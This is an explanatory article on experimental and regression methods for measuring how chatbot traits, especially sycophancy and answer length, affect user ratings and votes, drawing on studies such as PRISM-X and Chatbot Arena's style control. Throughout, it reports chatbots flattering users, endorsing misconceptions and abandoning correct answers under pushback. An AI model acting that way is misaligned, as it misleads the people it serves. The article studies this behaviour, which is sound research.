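# How experiments measure the effect of a chatbot's traits on what users prefer

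## What it means for a trait to cause a preference

A chatbot's traits are stable features of how it answers, such as how long its replies are, how warm it sounds and how readily it agrees. Experiments on these traits measure whether changing one of them changes what users prefer. A preference here is something a researcher can record, such as a rating, a choice between two models or a return visit. Much of the recent work concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user more than the facts or independent judgement warrant. The results matter to developers because they train many assistants to satisfy human judgements, so a trait that users reward may grow stronger from one model to the next.

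Even if users rate agreeable answers higher than other answers, agreement may not be the reason. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-analyzed three collections of human votes on chatbot answers and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the widest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Someone who votes for an agreeable answer in such a case may be voting for it because it is correct, and the votes alone can't distinguish that from a preference for agreement.

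### Two possible ratings for one exchange

In a single exchange, one user sends one message at a particular moment and rates the answer. Y(1) is the rating this user would give if the answer had the trait, and Y(0) is the rating the same user would give if the answer lacked the trait but were otherwise the same. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes, and the causal effect of the trait on this exchange is the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0). If the user would rate a flattering answer 72 out of 100 and the same answer without the flattery 70, the effect is 2 points, whatever the difference in average ratings between flattering and plain answers across the whole service.

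Nobody can observe both ratings, because the user reads and rates only one answer. Showing the same user the second answer a minute later doesn't supply the missing rating, because the user now knows more about the subject and has the first answer to compare it with. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a person who has a headache, takes an aspirin, and later has no headache. The person before the aspirin and the person after it are two different experimental units, each with one outcome missing, and the headache might have gone away anyway.

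The usual response, which *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) credits to a 1986 article by Holland, is to estimate the average treatment effect instead of the effect in a single case. For a chatbot trait, this is the mean rating if every user got the chatbot with the trait, minus the mean rating if every user got the comparison version.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate that average. If a coin toss decides who gets the trait, the users who get it are a random draw from everyone in the study, so their mean rating is a fair estimate of the mean that everyone would have given with the trait. The same holds for the users who don't get it and the mean without the trait. On average, the toss balances the two groups on both recorded characteristics (age, topic) and unrecorded ones (mood, vanity). Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a drug is slightly harmful on average,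 with an effect of about −0.5. If a doctor knows which patients will benefit and treats only those, the treated patients' average outcome is 2.17 higher than the untreated patients'. If the doctor instead decides by coin toss, the difference is −0.55. A chatbot service that lets users choose the chatbot's persona is closer to the first case, since people who enjoy flattery will tend to choose a flattering persona.

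With one rating per user, the estimate and its standard error are:

effect = (mean rating with the trait) − (mean rating without it)

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the ratings in the two groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of users. In a large study, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. The formula omits a term for how much the effect differs from user to user, which can't be estimated from the data because each exchange yields only one rating. As Chattopadhyay and Imbens (2024) note in *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments*, the usual variance estimate is therefore conservative in general, and unbiased when the effect is the same for everyone. The interval may therefore be a little too wide, which is acceptable here.

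An average effect can hide opposite effects on different users. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a controversial topic with a chatbot that took a randomly chosen side. Mean satisfaction was 3.43 out of 5 with the model that argued for the motion and 3.54 with the model that argued against it, which was not a significant difference. Yet people who already supported the motion were more satisfied with the model that supported it, and opponents were more satisfied with the model that opposed it. Agreement with the user therefore affected satisfaction, even though the model's side had no clear effect on average. Sycophancy also depends on how the model's position relates to the user's, so an experimenter has to define it relative to each user's view.

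### A worked example: sycophancy and length

In this invented example, a chatbot service offers a brief mode and a detailed mode, and its log holds 1,000 rated answers, 500 from each. The model is sycophantic in 400 of the detailed answers and 100 of the brief ones. Users also like detail for its own sake. There are no other differences between the two modes or between the people who use them.

| Mean rating, 0–100 | Brief answers | Detailed answers | All answers |
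|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 56 (100 answers) | 72 (400 answers) | 68.8 |
| Not sycophantic | 50 (400 answers) | 70 (100 answers) | 54.0 |
| Gap | 6 | 2 | 14.8 |

An analyst who ignores length compares 68.8 with 54.0 and reports that sycophancy adds 14.8 points. The gap is only 6 points among brief answers and 2 among detailed ones. The overall gap is larger because four in five sycophantic answers are detailed, compared with one in five of the others. Length is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the presence of the trait and the preference, so the two correlate more strongly than the trait itself can account for.

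Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In the kidney-stone data that Ding reworks, one treatment succeeds more often than the other on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). It still looks worse overall because the patients who received it more often had large stones.

Suppose the service now runs an experiment on 1,000 new exchanges, each with a different user and again half in each mode. A coin toss decides whether each answer is sycophantic, so brief and detailed answers each make up about half of both groups. The mean rating is 64 for sycophantic answers and 60 for the others. The gap of 4 is the average of the effects in the two modes, 6 and 2. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is √(400/500 + 400/500), or 1.26, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5. With only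 100 users in each group, the same gap would have an interval from about −1.5 to 9.5, which leaves open whether there is any effect.

The analyst could also have got 4 from the old log by averaging the gaps in the two modes. That works only because length was the sole confounder and the log recorded it. With a real log, the analyst would have to account for correctness, formatting, topic and the user's mood, and could not be sure that the list of confounders was complete.

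Adjusting for length can also be a mistake. Suppose there were no modes, and the answers grew longer because praise takes up words. Length would then be a mediator, something the trait changes which in turn changes preference. Comparing answers within length bands would remove the part of sycophancy's effect that comes from added length. The table is consistent with both this case and the first, so the analyst has to know how the answers were produced to tell which one applies.

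### How experimenters vary a trait

The simplest method is selection, in which a researcher sorts existing answers by whether they have the trait and shows users one kind or the other. The answers are natural, but those with the trait may also differ from those without it in other ways. In rewriting, the researcher edits one answer, by hand or with a second model, to add or remove the trait, which keeps most of the content fixed. Both methods suit single answers better than live conversations, where the model has to respond to whatever the user types next.

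To give a chatbot a trait in conversation, most of the studies here use a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts and the user usually does not see. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which alters the model itself by training it further on examples of the trait. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring prompts, which is that the model stays constant and only the instruction varies, and others can read and copy that instruction. However, a user's own requests can override a prompt. This is one reason why Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction added to the model's internal activations that strengthens or weakens a trait by a chosen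 amount.

The experimenter also decides how many versions each person uses. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used this design. It tested four versions of one base model, three with different system prompts and one without a persona prompt, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. Participants in such a study rate their version without comparing it to the others, but some people rate more generously than others, which adds noise when the experimenter compares versions.

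In a within-subject design, each participant uses several versions and serves as their own baseline. This removes much of the noise, but using the first version changes the person who then uses the second. An ordinary model may seem cold only because the participant used a flattering one first. Experimenters therefore randomise the order and check whether it affected the results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used both an ordinary and a more sycophantic model, and the outcome was their choices on decision tasks. If the ordinary model's effect had come only from contrast with the sycophantic one, it should have differed when the ordinary model came second. The researchers found no such difference.

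### What counts as a preference

Studies record preference in several ways, and each captures something slightly different.

- A rating is a score on a scale, given after an answer or a conversation. The wording decides what it measures: satisfaction, trust, likeability and helpfulness are separate questions.
- A choice or vote picks one answer or model out of two or more. It shows which one the user likes better and leaves out by how much.
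- A ranking puts several answers in order, and so holds more information than a single choice.
- Willingness to pay is the most that a user would give up for access, which puts a preference in units of money.
- Return is whether the user comes back. Most experiments can record only a stated intention to do so; a deployed service can count actual visits.

These measures sometimes change together, but a trait can also affect some and not others. In the experiments behind *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a chatbot with a weaker service orientation scored lower on satisfaction, on a general user-experience scale and on the intention to keep using it. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to a model on weekdays for four weeks. On scales of 0 to 100, versions that sought a relationship with the user scored 7.4 points higher for engagingness and 5.4 points higher for likeability than versions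 that avoided one. The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, so whether users preferred the relationship-seeking model depends on the measure used.

Choices raise the same difficulty. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say their pick understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The result is therefore good evidence about which AI people want to talk to but weak evidence about which one's advice they value.

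### The effect of a prompt and the effect of a trait

The invented service now runs a second experiment. It writes a system prompt that asks the model to agree with users, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether each user gets the model with or without the prompt. All the answers given with the prompt are sycophantic, and none of the others are. But the prompt also makes answers more detailed, so 80% of the prompted answers are detailed, compared with 20% of the rest. The two groups' means are 68.8 and 54.0, a gap of 14.8, which is the same as the gap in the confounded log.

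The randomisation worked, and the prompt raises ratings by 14.8 points. But that figure is nearly four times too large as a measure of sycophancy's effect for responses of a given length. The prompt is a bundled treatment, meaning that it changes several traits at once, so nobody can attribute its effect to one of them.

This difficulty affects experiments with text in general. Analysts usually want to know the effect of a feature inside a text but can randomise only whole texts (Egami and colleagues, 2018, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*). Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, work out when comparing randomly assigned texts recovers the effect of one feature. It does so only if the text's other features are statistically independent of the one under study or make no difference to the outcome on average. In their made-up example about campaign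 advertisements, where both conditions fail, negative advertising lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, but a perfectly randomised experiment would give an estimate of 10.7. They also reviewed political science articles from 2015 to 2019 that used text as a treatment, and judged that another feature might account for the result in 66% of the 29 survey experiments.

Chatbot prompts can also change traits they weren't meant to change. Eder and colleagues prompted their model to be extroverted or introverted, then gave it a standard personality questionnaire. As intended, the introverted version scored 1.27 for extroversion on a five-point scale and the extroverted version scored 5.00. But the extroverted version also scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness, and lower on negative emotion. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that when a model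 plays the part of a user, a prompt that changes only the user's attitude to risk can also shift which colour of phone case the model picks.

It is not always clear which traits are separate from sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters judged chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy, and the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement, 1.85 in obsequiousness and 0.46 in excitement. These could be three traits or three parts of one trait. Accuracy raises a similar problem. Naveed and Fain's strongest sycophantic prompt cut the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 8.7% on a truthfulness test in which the questioner kept pushing back. Giving way on a correct answer is arguably part of being sycophantic, in which case adjusting for accuracy would remove part of the trait being studied. Fong and Grimmer similarly treat the harsh tone of a negative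 advertisement as part of the treatment. It is harder to argue that excitement is part of sycophancy, because a model can be excited about a user's plan and still point out the flaw in it.

According to Ding's textbook, an effect is well defined only if the treatment has no hidden versions. A lower body-mass index can come from diet, exercise or surgery, and its effect on lifespan may depend on the method. Likewise, praising a weak draft and endorsing a false claim are both sycophantic, but users may not reward them equally.

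Even when an edit changes only the intended trait in a chatbot's text, readers can infer other things from it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changed where people thought it was. Users may likewise infer that a flattering assistant is a companion product or has little expertise, and rate it accordingly. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which researchers ask participants about background matters that the manipulation should not affect and check whether the answers differ between groups.

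A company deciding whether to ship a particular prompt needs to know the effect of that prompt, side effects included, and simple randomisation is enough to measure it. A researcher who claims that people like sycophancy must also assume that nothing else relevant changed. One way to support that assumption is to separately vary another trait that may have changed along with sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied sycophancy and a friendly, human-like style independently. They found that the effect of sycophancy on people's stated likelihood of returning depended somewhat on the style, though the confidence interval for that dependence reached zero. Another way is a manipulation check, which measures whether the intended trait changed, by how much, and what else changed with it. A check can reveal that answers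 grew longer or less accurate, but it cannot rule out a change in some feature that nobody measured.

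## What existing preference votes can show

Large collections of preference votes already exist because companies use them to train and rank chatbots. Researchers can search these votes for traits that winning answers tend to have, which costs much less than running an experiment. But because nobody assigned the traits at random, researchers have to rely on regression, which compares answers that differ in one measured feature and are alike in the other measured features.

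### Predicting votes from the features of answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential example. It used hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. The researchers drew 15,000 random pairs from the dataset's helpfulness section and had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, empathetic, concise or authoritative. Two of the features concerned agreement with the user's stated or implied preferences, biases and beliefs.

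Each feature φ takes the value +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if the two are about equal. A logistic regression then predicts the vote:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Each α is the coefficient for one feature. If the two answers differ only in that feature, the one with more of it wins with probability σ(α). The researchers fitted a Bayesian version, which starts by assuming that every coefficient is probably close to zero and moves the estimates away from zero only as far as the votes support.

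The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of votes that the researchers had held back. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to predict preferences was right about 72% of the time. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to roughly 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also did better, other things being equal.

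It is less clear whether the agreement feature measures sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the human's preferences and beliefs, and an answer can do that without flattery, for example by giving a vegetarian the meatless recipe she asked for. The later re-analysis in *From Preference Data to Personalization* used a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preference for agreement depended on the claim's validity, the user's openness to correction, the subject, and how the dataset's creators collected the votes.

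Sharma and colleagues also had trouble separating the effects of the two agreement features. Answers that match a user's stated views often match their implied views too, so the votes contain little information about which kind of match matters, and they reported only the combined effect. Warmth and sycophancy would be hard to separate for the same reason in any dataset where the warm answers are nearly always the sycophantic ones.

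The researchers removed their features one at a time and refitted the regression each time to see whether an unmeasured feature might be distorting the results. The general pattern held. This check is useful, but it covers only the kinds of feature already on the list. The list included concision, for example, but no direct count of an answer's length.

The same paper also shows that how often a sycophantic answer wins depends heavily on the answer it is compared with. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and produced persuasive answers endorsing them, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts for each. They scored these answers with the preference model used in training Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. The sycophantic answer outscored a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. But it usually scored lower than a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and even on the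 hardest misconceptions it won only 45% of the time. Much of its advantage over bare corrections therefore came from detail and persuasive writing. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. These judges did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their votes measure how well they could spot a convincing falsehood and provide little evidence about whether people like being agreed with.

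### Adding length and formatting to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Its leaderboard turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores sets the odds that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

If model A's score β_A is 0.4 higher than model B's, A should win about 60% of their battles. A high score may come from better content, or from long, neatly formatted answers that voters happen to like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, tried to separate the two by adding style terms to the regression:

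P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and each γ is the coefficient for one z value. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, which for length gives (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B). A gap of 20 tokens, or word pieces, is therefore 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalised these ratios so that the coefficients could be compared.

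| Style terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Of the four style terms in the regression, length has the largest effect. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage on the normalised length scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

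Such estimates can depend heavily on which other features the regression includes. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so without a length term, the coefficient for lists also reflects whatever voters like about long answers. An unmeasured feature could be inflating the length coefficient in the same way.

The model scores account for each model's general strength, so the length coefficient comes mainly from comparing battles between the same two models in which the length gap differed. This guards against confounding when a model is both better and wordier than its rivals. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better. It described its analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomised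 trials of length and formatting.

LMArena (now Arena) later extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding the number of emojis and a five-level sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Arena's *sentiment control* page acknowledges that positive answers may also be better answers, which the regression can't rule out. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

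More recently, the site has corrected for biases unrelated to an answer's content. In March 2026 it began converting a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly sampled models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. When the site began counting these votes in May, it added a term to the regression for each bias.

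Arena's corrections are more reliable when they adjust for something it controls. For example, it shows new and leading models more often than others, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that it reweights the votes so that this doesn't distort the scores. Arena sets those sampling probabilities itself, but it doesn't control which answers are long or flattering. A style term also can't show whether the winning answer was true. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference.

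### PRISM-X: four models compared blind

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows what a controlled comparison of models and a regression on traits can each establish, because it used both. The researchers trained new models on ratings of chatbot answers that 1,500 people had given in 2023 for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, came back to try the new models.

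Each participant used four models:

- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta;
- a pooled model, which is the base model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- a personalised model, fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a small learned component for each user;
- a prompted model, without this fine-tuning, whose system prompt described the user.

Participants had four rounds of conversation, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening prompt, saw all four models' responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers hid the models' names and randomised their positions on the screen.

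| Model | Favourite opening response | Rating, compared with base | Weekly payment, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

To analyse the choices, the researchers used a conditional logit, a regression for which option someone picks from a set:

P(picks model j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + e^(v₃) + e^(v₄))

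Here v_j is a score for model j, built from coefficients for its features. Anything that is the same for all four models, such as the prompt or the participant's mood, adds an equal amount to every score and cancels out, so the regression compares options only within a single choice. The odds ratio between two models is the ratio of their chances of being picked. For the personalised and base models, the raw shares give 31.8/22.0, or 1.45. The published odds ratio is 1.46, from a regression that also includes choices in which some responses failed to load and adjusts for those failures. Each person made several choices, which are likely to resemble one another, so the researchers clustered the standard errors to allow for that similarity.

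A mixed-effects model of the ratings gave each participant a separate baseline, so that generous and strict raters could be analysed together. Both fine-tuned models scored clearly higher than the base model. The personalised model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from fine-tuning on people's preferences in general.

Every participant tried all four models, which appeared in random positions, so the differences in the table are effects of the models themselves. Participants ranked the rightmost model first in 28.6% of rounds, slightly more than the 25% expected if position had no effect. This doesn't favour any model on average, since each was equally likely to be there. The votes from Arena's converted chats favoured the left position instead, so a position bias measured on one interface may not apply to another.

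### Why the trait scores remain associations

To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user and 0.46 higher for specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content. They scored 0.11 lower for opinionatedness. Their opening responses were 71 characters longer on average. The same participants talked to all four models on the same subjects, so these differences are effects of the fine-tuning, at least as GPT-5.4 measured them.

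The researchers then regressed the preference ratings on all four trait scores at once, also controlling for response length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness made no detectable difference.

The study can't establish how much sycophancy contributed to the fine-tuned models' lead in ratings. The researchers controlled which models each participant used, but not how sycophantic each conversation became, so the association between sycophancy and ratings, 2.25 rating points per point of sycophancy, may not be causal. If it were, the 0.50-point increase in sycophancy from fine-tuning would account for about 1.1 points of the lead. That is around a sixth of the total, which is about 6.9 points when the average for the two fine-tuned models is compared with the average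 for the two others.

Part of the reason is that users influence how sycophantic the model is. In the longer conversations, when a user's message was one point more sycophantic towards the model, the model's next reply was 0.151 points more sycophantic. The model's influence on the user was smaller, at 0.057 points. Someone who is already enjoying a conversation may praise the model, receive praise in return and then give a high rating. Flattery would then be associated with higher ratings even if it had not raised them.

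Differences in content outside the four scored traits, such as accuracy, could also explain the result. A reply that rightly tells users they have a good idea may look sycophantic to an automated grader. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 again and got very similar scores, which shows that its grading was consistent but not whether it was correct.

A further regression addresses some alternative explanations by predicting which of the four models a participant ranked first, so that differences between people and between topics cancel out. With length and the other traits held constant, each point of sycophancy still multiplied the odds of first place by 1.18. For one of four otherwise equal models, this would raise the chance of being ranked first from 25% to about 28%. The association is therefore unlikely to exist only because agreeable people or easy topics bring out both flattery and high ratings.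 But the conversations still differed from one another, and the models differed in ways that the four scores don't capture. To test whether flattery itself raises preference, an experimenter would have to change only the flattery in an answer, which studies that rewrite answers attempt to do.

### Length as a confounder and as a mediator

Length was strongly associated with which opening response users chose. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being picked by 1.57. If four responses are equally attractive, each has a 25% chance. If one is 100 characters longer but they are otherwise equally attractive, its chance is 1.57/(1.57 + 3), or 34%, and each of the others has a 22% chance. With only two responses, the longer one would be picked 61% of the time. The responses averaged only about 300 characters, so 100 characters is a large difference.

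In a rough calculation, length alone comes close to reproducing the whole ranking of the models. The average opening response was 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. If participants had chosen on length alone, with the odds ratio of 1.57, each fine-tuned model would have received 29% of the choices, the base model 23% and the prompted model 19%. The actual shares were 31.8% and 28.5% for the two fine-tuned models, 22.0% for the base model and 17.7% for the prompted model.

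An analyst still can't tell from the votes alone whether to control for length. As in the earlier example of the invented chatbot service, adjusting for length removes a bias if length is a confounder but hides part of sycophancy's effect if length is a mediator.

In PRISM-X, length is a mediator of the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning came first and made the responses longer. The unadjusted comparison gives the whole effect, while the regression that adjusts for length estimates how much fine-tuning would help if it left length unchanged. After this adjustment, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model on all the preference measures tested. The pooled model lost much of its lead, and the prompted model's deficit was no longer significant in the choices and rankings.

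Even this narrower estimate can be wrong. Suppose fine-tuning only adds 100 characters of padding, which users neither like nor dislike. Suppose also that half of all questions get a thorough answer, which is 100 characters longer and scores 70 points instead of 60.

| | Ordinary answer (60 points) | Thorough answer (70 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 200 characters | 300 characters |
| Fine-tuned model | 300 characters | 400 characters |

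Both models average 65 points, so the fine-tuning has no effect. But among 300-character answers, the base model's are all thorough and the fine-tuned model's are all ordinary. An analyst who controls for length would conclude that fine-tuning lowers ratings by 10 points. This happens because thoroughness, which nobody measured, affects both length (the mediator) and the rating. Randomising the models doesn't prevent this, because length was not randomised.

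If something similar happened in PRISM-X, the adjustment would have made the fine-tuned models look worse than they should. It would then understate the personalised model's remaining lead and explain part of the pooled model's losses. Other unmeasured features could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. The length-adjusted figure of 2.25 for sycophancy is uncertain for the same reasons. It may be too low if flattery appeals to users partly because it makes answers longer, or too high if flattering answers tend to have some other quality that users like.

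Adjusting for a mediator sometimes clearly makes sense. About 6.7% of the PRISM-X conversations contained a technical failure, the pooled model had more server errors than the others, and a failed opening response lowered its own rating by about 55 points. Adjusting for failures increased the pooled model's lead over the base model from 2.26 points to 4.33. The failures resulted from which model the participant was using, but a researcher who wants to compare the models' answers is not interested in server reliability. A hidden common cause like thoroughness is also less likely here, because the failures presumably had little to do with what the participant had asked.

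### How well different measures agree

PRISM-X recorded several measures of preference for the same conversations and checked how often two measures ranked the same model first. Ratings and willingness to pay agreed most often, in 72.3% of cases. Choosing at random among four models would produce agreement 25% of the time.

Participants were not perfectly consistent even when the questions were nearly the same. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of rounds. Some of this inconsistency is noise, since a participant who barely distinguishes between two models may put either one ahead. Such noise makes every estimate less precise and, in a choice model, pulls odds ratios towards 1. A trait's effect on a carefully considered preference could therefore be somewhat larger than its effect on a quick vote.

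The willingness-to-pay figures add less evidence than the 72.3% might suggest. The payments were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by naming a high price, and they answered both questions right after the same conversations.

Agreement between these stated preferences and behaviour was much lower, at roughly 30–39%. The behavioural measures were which model a participant wrote to first after the opening responses and how much they wrote to each. Participants were somewhat more likely to write first to the personalised model than to the base model (odds ratio 1.14). The pooled model had no such advantage, although participants rated it well above the base model.

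The low agreement suggests that time spent and stated preference are different quantities. It is weaker evidence that either one is false. Ratings may miss what people really want, but the behavioural measures have weaknesses too. Participants were told to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, so someone might have written more to a model because they were undecided about it or kept having to correct it. A company that measures success by message count could reach a different conclusion about a trait from one that asks for ratings.

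### Simulated users

Because human studies are slow and expensive, developers often ask a language model to stand in for users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the role of each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, it ranked the four models after reading the participant's conversations with them. In the other, it talked to the models itself before ranking them.

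The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and τ is the share of those pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Compared with the participant's own ranking | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
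| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the four models' overall scores, calculated from all the rankings, correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human ones. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. A high correlation is also less impressive with only four models to rank, and the version of GPT-4o that read the human conversations still reversed the top two.

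List order affected the simulated users' rankings far more than the real users'. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first best in 44.9% of rounds and the model listed last best in 7.2%. A developer who always listed the new model first would see it win because of its position alone.

On average, sycophancy, specificity and length predicted first place about equally well for real and simulated users, which is encouraging for research on traits. However, simulated users who held their own conversations cared less about relationship-seeking, and the conversations also differed. On a scale from 1 to 10, simulated users averaged 3.41 for sycophancy towards the model, compared with 1.18 for people, and the models' replies to them were 0.41 points more sycophantic than their replies to people. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became slightly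 less so in its next reply, whereas with people it became more so. In a simulated experiment on sycophancy, users would therefore encounter a different amount of the trait than real users would, and their conversations would develop differently. The simulator, GPT-4o with a written profile, was fairly basic. Newer methods that train the simulator on human behaviour may do better, but PRISM-X did not test them.

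## Rewriting answers to change one attribute

In a rewriting experiment on flattery, judges compare two versions of the same answer, one edited to be more flattering. If judges pick the more flattering version in most pairs, and the edits changed nothing else, neither the difficulty of the questions nor the quality of the advice can explain the result.

A language model usually does the rewriting, and it seldom changes only the intended attribute. It may also correct the spelling, add detail or drop a caveat. Much of the research on this design deals with these unwanted changes, and most of it uses automated judges instead of people. Many of these judges are reward models, which developers train on human votes to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use the scores from reward models to train chatbots, so an experiment on a reward model measures what that training would reinforce,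 which can differ from what people like.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

An early study with human judges changed the tone of answers by instructing the models instead of editing the text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to be assertive, to be cautious, or to use complex or simple language. A baseline condition had no such instruction. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 answers. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Using separate groups was sensible because the study also found that people who had just checked for errors gave quality ratings that followed those errors more closely.

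The assertive and complex instructions slightly raised the quality ratings, and the cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated answers. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed.

| Instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
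| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

When the chatbot had no special instruction, crowdworkers marked mistakes in about a fifth as many answers as the researchers did. The proportion was less than a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. The researchers found mistakes in 20.3% of answers written with no special instruction and 24.6% of assertive answers, but they checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so this difference could easily be chance. The contrast between assertive and cautious answers is stronger evidence, since the crowdworkers' figure was about 22 percentage points below the researchers' for assertive answers and 5 points below for cautious ones. If people overlook mistakes in confident answers, they may prefer those answers partly because they think they are more accurate.

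The study doesn't isolate the effect of assertiveness on quality ratings, because the models wrote new answers under each instruction. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison of errors, but the requests a cautious model still answers may be the easier ones. Assertiveness was also hard to separate from complexity of language, since people rated answers in simple language as less assertive.

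### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how attributes such as length and sentiment affect reward models, without using human judges. They asked GPT-4o to reverse one attribute of an existing text and change nothing else, but it often made other changes and nearly always corrected typos.

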